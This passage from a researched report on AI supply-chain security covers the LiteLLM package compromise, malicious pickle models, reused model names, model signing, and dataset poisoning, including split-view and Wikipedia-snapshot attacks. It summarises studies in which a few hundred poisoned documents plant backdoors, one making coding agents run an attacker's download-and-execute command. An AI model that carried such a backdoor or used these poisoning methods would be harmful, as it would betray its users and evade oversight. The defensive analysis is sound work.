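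| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the release repository's protections and changes the source from `BerriAI/litellm` to the lookalike `Berri-AI/litellm` |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
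| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff find out |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 13:51 | Exposure ends on GitHub's image registry |
| 14:20 | Exposure ends on Docker Hub, the other image registry |

According to Wang's later account, the GitHub token came from the agent tool, an experimental system that let AI agents propose code changes. The tool needed a token to do that, and someone had given it one with all of the owner's rights. LiteLLM at first believed that the token had come from the logs of an exposed server, and some early coverage repeats this.

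The attacker had the owner's token, but first tried the quieter method of getting the change to the release repository approved in the normal way. That failed because the approval rules were strict, so they used the token to switch the restrictions off.

A release also normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier in the week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Wang argues that relaxing the rule did not decide the outcome, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the original rule anyway.

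The malicious version was on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) rounds this to two hours and reports that Wiz, a security company, estimated 49,000 downloads. This is well below the March figure, but neither number measures how many machines ran the malware because, as PyTorchKR notes, download counts include mirrors and build system caches.

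The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM. Running `pip` again would have triggered it, because `pip` is a Python program. The malware also searched for the database where a LiteLLM gateway stores its keys to model providers. According to Wiz, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they gave access to.

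### Which repository the attestation named

It is unclear whether users could have caught the October release by comparing the repository in its attestation with `BerriAI/litellm`. Public accounts do not appear to identify that repository or confirm that the PyPI files had an attestation. LiteLLM says only that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release.

PyPI requires the identity behind an attestation to match the project's registered publisher, which for LiteLLM was presumably a workflow in its release repository. The attacker left that repository in place but changed where it fetched the code. An attestation would therefore probably have named LiteLLM's genuine release repository, as it would for a legitimate release, and would not have mentioned the lookalike.

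If this is right, one of the defences that LiteLLM added after March, publishing from a separate repository, had the side effect of linking the certificate to a commit of the publishing instructions instead of the code. For Simon Willison's `llm`, one repository contains both the code and the publishing workflow, so the certificate links the wheel to a commit of the code. A user who followed the link in LiteLLM's certificate in October might have found the switch to `Berri-AI/litellm` if the release repository was public and they noticed the hyphen.

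The Docker images were no easier to check. LiteLLM had published a command that tests an image's signature against its signing key, and recommended taking the key from a fixed commit so that nobody could swap it. The official pipeline signed the malicious images, so this command would presumably have reported success. LiteLLM replaced the key two days later, and since mid-November it has signed releases without a stored key. That protects against key theft, but not against an attacker who can make the pipeline sign malicious images.

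### Whether Level 3 would have stopped the October attack

Even if LiteLLM's build platform had fully met Level 3, the attack would still have worked. Level 3 prevents builds from altering each other's caches and build steps from reading the signing secrets, but the attacker didn't need to do either. They told the pipeline to build different code, and an isolated builder would have built it too. SLSA acknowledges that isolation "does not ensure the source code or build configuration is well-intentioned".

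Level 3 might still have helped indirectly. It requires the platform to generate or verify every field of the provenance, which makes the record hard to falsify. If the record had included the repository from which the build fetched its code, an automated check could have rejected `Berri-AI/litellm`, even if a person would have missed the hyphen. But this works only if the builder records where the code came from as well as where the workflow is, and if users check that field.

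SLSA's reply is therefore convincing for TanStack but of little use for LiteLLM. The premise about control, which failed in October, is harder to repair than the one about isolation. A project can move to a better build platform, but the owner of its repositories, or anyone with the owner's token, can undo most of the protections it sets up.

### A correct name with the wrong owner

In the LiteLLM attack, the false repository had a slightly different name. With the npm flaw from the previous section, which Bloom Security found, a stranger could register the exact name once its owner had abandoned it. The expected name then no longer identified the people the user had decided to trust.

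Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that GitHub took almost four months to fix the flaw after Bloom reported it. Together, the exposed packages had more than 10 million downloads. Bloom, which sells protection for companies, also says it blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. This shows that agents do try to install such packages, though this one may have been harmless at the time.

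Users should compare the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner wherever a registry or certificate provides them. This check also catches a lookalike, as long as the record includes the repository that supplied the code.

### Alerts, source attestations and rebuilding

SLSA discusses several further defences in its account of the TanStack attack. The table applies three of them to each incident.

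| Defence | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when a failed run publishes something | No, because the attackers bypassed the pipeline | Yes | Probably not |
| Require attestations about the source | Only by refusing every release | No, because the official source was unchanged | Yes, if they cover the release repository |
| Rebuild from the official source and compare | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with false alarms |

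The alert takes the least effort. Both TanStack runs that published malware failed because a test step caught a problem, but only after the attacker had used the stolen token. SLSA says that monitoring for publications from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. However, this alert would miss malware that lets the tests pass, because the run would succeed. The October release seems to have gone through LiteLLM's pipeline normally. A broader alert, for any upload without a matching run, would also have caught the March attack.

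Somebody has to be awake to act on an alert. Version 1.107.0 appeared at 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and LiteLLM's staff found out more than an hour later. They then had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

Source attestations are better suited to the October attack. The attacker failed to get the change approved and had to switch off the protections, which LiteLLM could in principle have found in its own logs. A source attestation would let users see this too, and they could refuse any release that followed an unreviewed change. This works only if the attestations cover the release repository and the owner's token can't produce them. Attestations for the lookalike repository wouldn't help, because the attacker owned it and could have given it any review process.

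A record of approvals alone would not have been enough. It would have correctly shown that two engineers' accounts took part in the October release, as the relaxed rule required, but been misleading about the people involved.

Independent rebuilding has the best results in the table because it doesn't rely on the original pipeline. A rebuilder working from LiteLLM's public code in March would have produced a package without the malware, and TanStack's altered cache would not have reached a rebuilder's separate machines. SLSA suggests that users can download from a trusted rebuilder instead of the original registry, which protects them even if nobody compares the rebuilt package with the original in time. With malicious releases lasting about two hours on PyPI, a comparison published the next day helps only people who wait before installing.

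The comparison can be untidy in practice. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the October release's source archive with LiteLLM's public code file by file. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit labelled version 1.108.0. Apart from five edited files, the archive matched a different commit, made almost two hours later. Four of the edits added a harmless line that clean releases also had. The fifth added a line to copy a folder of malware into the installed package, but the archive did not include the folder.

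No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained that line, so a rebuild would have exposed the attack. But a check that required an exact match would also have rejected the clean version 1.106.2, and people soon ignore alarms that go off at every release. Rebuilding is much more useful when a project releases exactly the code its tag points to.

The rebuilder also has to find the right source without relying on the suspect release. Someone who rebuilt version 1.107.0 from `Berri-AI/litellm` could have reproduced the malware exactly and reported a match. A rebuild of `postmark-mcp` would also match, because the developer himself wrote the malicious line that copied users' emails to him.

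## Model pulls: signed weights and what they leave open

Rebuilding works for packages because a second machine can repeat the build. Almost nobody can afford to repeat the training of a large model, so people who download models have to rely on other evidence.

A model download, or pull, usually starts with a line of code that gives an account name and a model name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, and the program uses the newest commit unless the user specifies a revision. It then fetches the files, including the weights (often split into several very large files), the configuration, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model works with. Some repositories also contain scripts. Finally, the program loads the weights into memory.

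Three different things can go wrong on the way:

- Loading the model can run an attacker's code.
- The name can lead to someone else's model.
- The weights can be exactly the ones the publisher released, but trained to misbehave.

A signature is good protection against a swapped model. It offers little protection against malicious code from the publisher, and none against a backdoor the publisher trained into the weights.

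### Code that runs when a model loads

Many older models store their weights as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving data, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding that data. Those instructions can call functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. The safetensors format avoids this problem because it holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Recent versions of PyTorch, the library that most often loads pickle files of weights, also restrict what a pickle can do unless the user turns the restriction off.

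Hugging Face scans pickle files with Picklescan, a tool that looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. The security company ReversingLabs found two models that got past it. Each began with code that connected to the attacker and handed over control of the machine. The attacker had compressed the files in an unusual format, which probably explains why Picklescan missed them. The format also stopped PyTorch's standard loader from opening them.

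The files were also damaged partway through, which exposed a second weakness. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, but Python runs pickle instructions one at a time and stops only when it reaches the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this by inserting one bad byte near the end of a harmless test file. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, and the code at the start of the file still ran.

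ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle damaged files. Screenshots of the repositories suggest the models had been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a real attack.

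Hugging Face scans pickle files instead of banning them, and a warning does not always block a download. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but anyone could still download. When Ali loaded its weights in a controlled test, they ran shell commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers.

A firm can avoid most of this trouble by refusing pickle files, but that protects only the weights. The fake Llama model that JFrog found ran its code through the configuration file, and other attackers ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports on a copy of an OpenAI model. The copy's description matched the original's almost word for word but told users to run a file called `loader.py`, which printed fake training output while it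 installed a credential stealer on Windows machines.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Pinning would not have made the script safe, because the script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site.

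### Names that change owner

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger can register the name, recreate a model under its old path and wait for other people's programs to download it. The npm flaw in trusted publishing worked in much the same way.

If the original model disappears, programs that load it stop working, which gives users some warning. They get no warning if the owner had transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect ends and the same line of code fetches the stranger's model.

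Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that lets customers deploy Hugging Face models. The researchers found models that Google still listed as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model with a hidden remote-control program. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container that ran it. The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names a stranger could register.

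Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have gone and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote that the problem remained for anyone who pulls models by name alone. It is unclear how Hugging Face responded.

Pinning the model to a commit is a simple defence. The stranger's new repository will not contain the old commit, so the download fails instead of silently delivering a different model. A firm that can't tolerate the interruption can keep its own copy, as Unit 42 recommends for sensitive systems.

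### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A pinned commit does not prove who made the files and is of little use once someone copies them to another site. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, provides a signature that can be copied along with the model.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods fit models badly. If the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine validly signed files from different versions. If the publisher signs everything as one block, a small edit to a configuration file requires re-signing many gigabytes, and users have to download the whole block to check any part of it.

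OMS puts one signature on a list of all the files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works as follows:

1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file with its digest.
3. It signs the manifest. The publisher can use Sigstore's short-lived certificates, a certificate from the company's own system, a self-signed certificate or an ordinary key pair.
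4. It stores the manifest, the signature and the certificate or key in a Sigstore bundle, a separate file that goes next to the model.
5. The user's program checks the signature and compares the signer with the one the user expects. It then computes the digest of every downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.

The bundle has the same format whichever kind of key the publisher uses, but only the Sigstore option adds an entry to the public log.

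Suppose a small firm signs a model that consists of three files. An attacker steals the firm's Hugging Face token and edits the chat template so that every reply includes a link to malware. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | `4be1…` | `4be1…` | Match |
| `tokenizer.json` | `a07c…` | `a07c…` | Match |
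| `chat_template.jinja` | `91d3…` | `e65f…` | **Mismatch** |

The check fails for the whole model, even though the weights are intact. If the attacker changes the manifest to list `e65f…`, the firm's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker signs a new manifest instead, a user who expects the firm's identity will reject it.

The attacker could also leave the three files alone and add a fourth, such as a script, so a careful check has to reject files that the manifest doesn't list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that model-hosting hubs could do this when a publisher uploads a model.

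All this assumes that the publisher signed every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates that people often edit later. In the example above, a signature on the weights alone would have passed. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack studied in the paper, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

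CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and checking it again just before loading. Early signing guards against an insider altering the model before publication. But a signature would not have protected users from the two models whose publisher changed the chat template in November 2026, because the publisher could have signed the new template too.

### The case for signing models with Sigstore

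*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for signing models with Sigstore. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Users have to take a model's description on trust, since a publisher can write anything there. Making a model is like making a package, with the training data as the dependencies, the training code as the source, and training as the build. Attackers can interfere at each point. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for sabotaging a training process, and in 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, which could have let thieves upload models under other people's names.

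Preventing all of this is probably impossible, so the aim is to detect it. The precedent is Certificate Transparency, which was built after a hacker broke into DigiNotar, an issuer of website certificates, in 2011. It records certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a forged one. Sigstore's log would do the same for models, and users could also check that they had received the same version as everyone else, not one prepared specially for them.

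Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the objections that other problems with open models are more urgent, that the tools are still changing too quickly, and that signing adds too much overhead. They reply that hubs can adopt signing without waiting for the rest of the software to settle. To answer the objection about overhead, they measured how long signing takes on a server with 240 GB of memory.

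| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 GB | 158 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 168 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 seconds |

For the larger models, computing the digests takes most of the signing time, and the signature adds only about half a second. Signing times jump once a model no longer fits in the server's memory. The small model's result implies a speed of nearly 30 GB per second, which is faster than most disks can read, so a laptop would probably take noticeably longer. Even so, the time needed seems a weak objection to signing. The largest model takes about 32 minutes to sign, but would take about five hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

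The argument is convincing for tampering by a hub or by someone with a stolen upload token. As with packages, it is weaker against lookalikes and where publishers don't watch the log. Maruseac, who co-wrote the paper, also leads the model-signing project. But the paper openly states the main limit, which is that a signature alone doesn't show what a model does or how someone made it.

### Who signs models

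NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each model's page has a "Signed" badge, and users can check the signature with the open-source tool.

In NVIDIA's instructions, the user downloads the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or got it elsewhere, would notice the change. The example of a signed model on NVIDIA's page is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it doesn't show that they match what Meta released.

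Google's Kaggle has prototyped a more automatic approach, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), in which the hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's hub identity. Publishers have nothing extra to do, so signing could spread quickly. But if the certificate contained only the account name and no permanent ID number, the problem of reused names would return.

Hugging Face does not appear to have adopted OMS. It lets publishers sign commits with their own long-lived keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of its models used this option. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. If that rate still holds, a user who insisted on signatures would have to give up nearly all of them.

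### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files its maker signed. The copy stores each weight less precisely, often in about 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually makes the copy.

When a third party quantises a model, the maker's signature does not cover the new copy, and the third party's signature does not connect it to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who adds a backdoor while quantising can still give the result a valid signature. To detect this, a user would have to quantise the original again and compare the two files.

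Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for quantised models. None of the repositories recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. Under Liu and Tsai's strict standard, which requires a record of every input, nobody could verify any of the 198. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the environment.

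Liu and Tsai's attempts to reproduce files are more informative. They chose four repositories that disclosed more than most and followed the published information exactly, but failed to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. Tiny differences in rounding had changed the stored weights, and some publishers had also used an undisclosed mix of precisions. After Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors.

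This part of the problem looks fixable. One compiler setting produced identical files on every machine tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure. If publishers used that setting and disclosed their inputs, outsiders could check quantised copies by rebuilding them, much as they do with packages. In both cases, a match would not help if the original was malicious.

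### Training records and bills of materials

Reproducing the original weights would be much harder than reproducing a quantised copy. Training is a far longer calculation, usually spread over many machines, and each step builds on the last, so a small early rounding difference can change the final weights. Even for one modest input to quantisation, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, Liu and Tsai got a different result when they recomputed it. Repeating a large training run would also cost about as much as the original.

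An AI bill of materials is an alternative that takes fewer resources. It lists what went into a model, such as datasets, earlier models and software, and the maker can sign it. CoSAI would also let makers sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. Users decide which makers to trust and stop trusting any that turn out to have lied.

A signed bill of materials is very useful after an incident. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned records, a firm with good bills of materials can quickly find which of its models used it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* notes that models' dependencies are currently often implicit and poorly tracked. But the signature shows only who wrote the list, so a dishonest maker can leave out the data that created a backdoor.

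Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to make claims about training data easier to check. The model's maker publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the whole training set without revealing it. The maker can later prove that a particular item was or was not in the set. Committing to 100 million items takes 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single item takes tens of microseconds. Such a proof could help settle a copyright dispute, for example.

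The proof covers the set that the maker committed to, which may not be the set that it used for training. Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss three ways to close that gap:

- **A trusted inspector.** The maker gives a regulator, for example, a full record of the training and the data. The maker has to reveal everything to the inspector.
- **A zero-knowledge proof.** This would prove that the training took place as described without revealing the data. As of 2025, no such system had worked at the scale of large models.
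- **Trusted hardware.** Special processors would sign a statement of what they ran and on which data. Users would then have to trust the hardware.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also lists efficiently linking data records to finished models as an open problem.

A reliable training record would still be useful, because an intruder who secretly trained a backdoor into an honest company's model would have to falsify the record or leave a visible trace. The record would help much less against a backdoor in the recorded data, because a large training set contains more text than anyone can read.

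### Looking for backdoors in the weights

The remaining option is to examine the weights themselves. Scanners such as Picklescan can't do this, because they look for dangerous code, and a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers.

Liu and Tsai tried to distinguish deliberate changes to a quantised model from harmless rounding differences. This was a relatively easy version of the task, because the examiner had an honest copy to compare with. Their statistics detected changes scattered evenly through the model only above a threshold of up to about 0.2% of the weights, so up to about 16 million altered weights could go undetected in a model with 8 billion. The threshold rises if the examiner has to allow for more kinds of machine. The statistics did not detect at all a targeted edit to the embedding, the part of the model that turns pieces of text into numbers. Liu and Tsai therefore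 recommend requiring an exact match.

A user who downloads a new model from a stranger usually has no trusted copy to compare it with. They can test how the model behaves, but they don't know what would trigger a backdoor, so a model with a backdoor could still answer thousands of test questions correctly.

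## Dataset feeds: fixing what was collected

A backdoor in a model's weights often starts as a small number of documents in its training data. People who train a model, or whose chatbot searches a collection of documents, therefore need to know they have the data they chose. How well a digest can verify this depends on how the publisher distributes the data.

### Files, lists and feeds

If a publisher ships a dataset as files, one digest fixes all of it, as it does for a package.

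Other publishers ship only a list of web addresses and leave each user to fetch the items. LAION-5B, a collection for training image models, lists five billion image addresses with captions. The images take up several hundred terabytes, and redistributing them could raise privacy and copyright problems. A digest of such a list fixes the addresses and captions but not the images, which website owners can replace at any time. To fix the images too, the publisher has to record a digest of each one when collecting it. LAION did release a version with digests, but Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that these covered the text of the address and caption, not the image.

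A feed, such as a supplier's nightly catalogue, keeps changing. Monday's digest will not match Tuesday's catalogue, so the supplier has to issue a new digest for every release. A shop could pin Monday's version, but its chatbot would soon be quoting old prices.

| Form | What one digest fixes | What the user also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every item | A reliable source for the digest |
| List of addresses | The addresses and captions | A digest of each item, recorded at collection |
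| Updating feed | One release | A new digest for each release, signed by the publisher |

### Pages that change after listing

Carlini and colleagues introduced an attack on lists of addresses that they call split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different things at the same address. It works as follows:

1. The publisher collects images and releases a list of their addresses and captions.
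2. The owner of one of the websites stops paying for its domain name.
3. The attacker buys the name and puts a different image at the old address.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's image with the original caption.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, and 0.01% of COYO-700M for the same amount. Older datasets are easier to attack because more of the domains hosting their images have lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting them.

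A much smaller share is enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images. In 60% of their attempts, the model mislabelled a chosen image as they intended. They also bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned only error messages. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

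### Edits timed to a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, works on data that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. People who train models use Wikipedia's official snapshots, which Wikipedia takes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. The timing matters because editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the snapshot. An edit made just before the program reaches the article goes into the snapshot and stays there, even if an editor reverses it an hour later.

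An attacker using this method could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in one snapshot. The estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing, but it ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, so a real attacker would poison far fewer articles. Many smaller Wikipedias are more exposed because their snapshots are easier to predict. The median across the other languages tested was 8.2%.

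A digest prevents split-view poisoning if the publisher recorded it before the attacker bought the domain. It doesn't prevent frontrunning, because the bad edit is already in the snapshot when the publisher computes the digest.

### What publishers have changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about split-view poisoning. By the time they revised their paper in 2024, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, came with a digest of each image. The researchers also added a digest-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no digests.

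Recorded digests are also useless if the download program doesn't check them. Two older collections of face photographs already had digests, but for each collection only one of the six most popular download programs could check them. Package attestations have the same problem.

Strict checking can also discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original digests. Website owners often resize or recompress images, which changes the digest. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it.

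Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order over a whole day, or hold each article for a while and then apply any corrections from trusted moderators. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions captured in the snapshot from 50% to 90%. They report that Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but do not report a change to the snapshots.

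### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the share of training data an attacker controls hardly matters. This is important because large models would be fairly safe if an attacker needed a fixed share, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words and word fragments.

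Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but wrote normally without it, when their training data included 250 poisoned documents; the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. A reviewer is unlikely to find so few documents by reading a sample. If the average document in that training set had about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

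Producing gibberish is much less harmful than stealing a password. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The study also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues taught a version of Llama to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuning result matters to more people because many firms that can't train a large model from scratch can fine-tune one on data from strangers. *Trained to betray* (Microsoft's Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents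 to run an attacker's code.

### Later tests with agents and web comments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing. One was a note about a software fix, with a passing statement that a certain file path now requires a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

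The backdoor survived, and when requests included a file path containing "anthropic", the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of them, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. The poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general tests, so ordinary testing would have missed the attack. Cruder poisoning is easier to notice. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model gets steadily worse at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of its training data grows.

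However, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. In that single training run, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. So the evidence that a few hundred documents are enough still covers only simple behaviours.

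An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely this is for comments posted on other people's websites. It simulates the comments using pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training models.

| Step | Share that passes |
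|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for training data | 5.5% |
| All three | About 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to plant 250 documents. But most of the failures are pages without comments, which the attacker can skip. On pages with comments, about 6,300 comments should be enough, and an automated program could easily post that many.

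The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favour one company over its rival, and the larger of these lost more of the bias in later training, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size. This may be because a general bias affects many ordinary answers, which later training can correct, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones.

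### Signed manifests and records of origin

Digests for each item are the basic control, and a signed manifest adds evidence of who vouches for them. The model-signing method from the previous section also suits datasets that ship as files. In *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) proposes one manifest for a model, its datasets and related files. CoSAI expects the method to extend to datasets once the software is ready. If a dataset ships as a list of addresses, the manifest would have to include a digest of the item at each address. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a transparency log for such lists, like the one proposed for models.

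A machine-readable record can state where each item came from and on what terms. Here is an invented example for one web page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | `garden-tips.example/roses` |
| Collected | 14 March 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| Digest | `7c1f…` |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution |
| Included in | Releases 12 to 15 |

With records like this, a developer can exclude every page with an unsuitable licence, or find everything that came from one website. But as with a model's bill of materials, a dishonest publisher can sign a false record.

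### Items that were malicious from the start

Suppose the owner of the gardening website dislikes AI companies and has set the site to send their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, a page from Poison Fountain instead of the advice on roses that human visitors see. Poison Fountain is a real service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. The crawler stores that page, and the publisher computes the page's digest and signs the manifest.

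Every check on this item will succeed for as long as the dataset exists. The digest matches because nobody has changed the page since the crawler collected it. The signature is genuine, the recorded source and time are correct, and the licence may be accurate too.

Poison of this kind has already reached public archives. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for pages from eight websites that Reddit users had said were serving such material. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. One older tarpit page had got into FineWeb, a popular training dataset. These numbers are small, and most of the pages were meant to waste crawlers' time rather than to plant a backdoor.

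Filters are unlikely to remove Poison Fountain's code. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the samples they checked by hand, but 93.6% of the code passed a standard set of filters for training data. Real code from GitHub passed at almost the same rate, 95.0%, because the filters check a file's form, not whether the code is correct.

Records help once someone has discovered the problem by other means, such as a tip from a visitor who saw both versions of the rose page. The publisher can then look up the gardening website, find every item from it and see that releases 12 to 15 are affected. A firm with bills of materials for its models can check which ones trained on those releases. Without records, the firm would have to search the text itself. A shared list of known bad digests would help little, because Poison Fountain writes a new page for almost every request. Of the 2,000 responses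 that Zhang and colleagues collected, 98% were unique.

The effect of removing the page depends on how the firm used the data. If its chatbot only searches the documents, deleting the page solves the problem from the next question onwards. If the firm trained a model on the page, deleting it doesn't change the model's weights. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but at a rate that varied from run to run. To be sure of removing the page's influence, the firm would have to return to a version of the model saved before the page was used and retrain without it.

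## Skills: when the instructions are the threat

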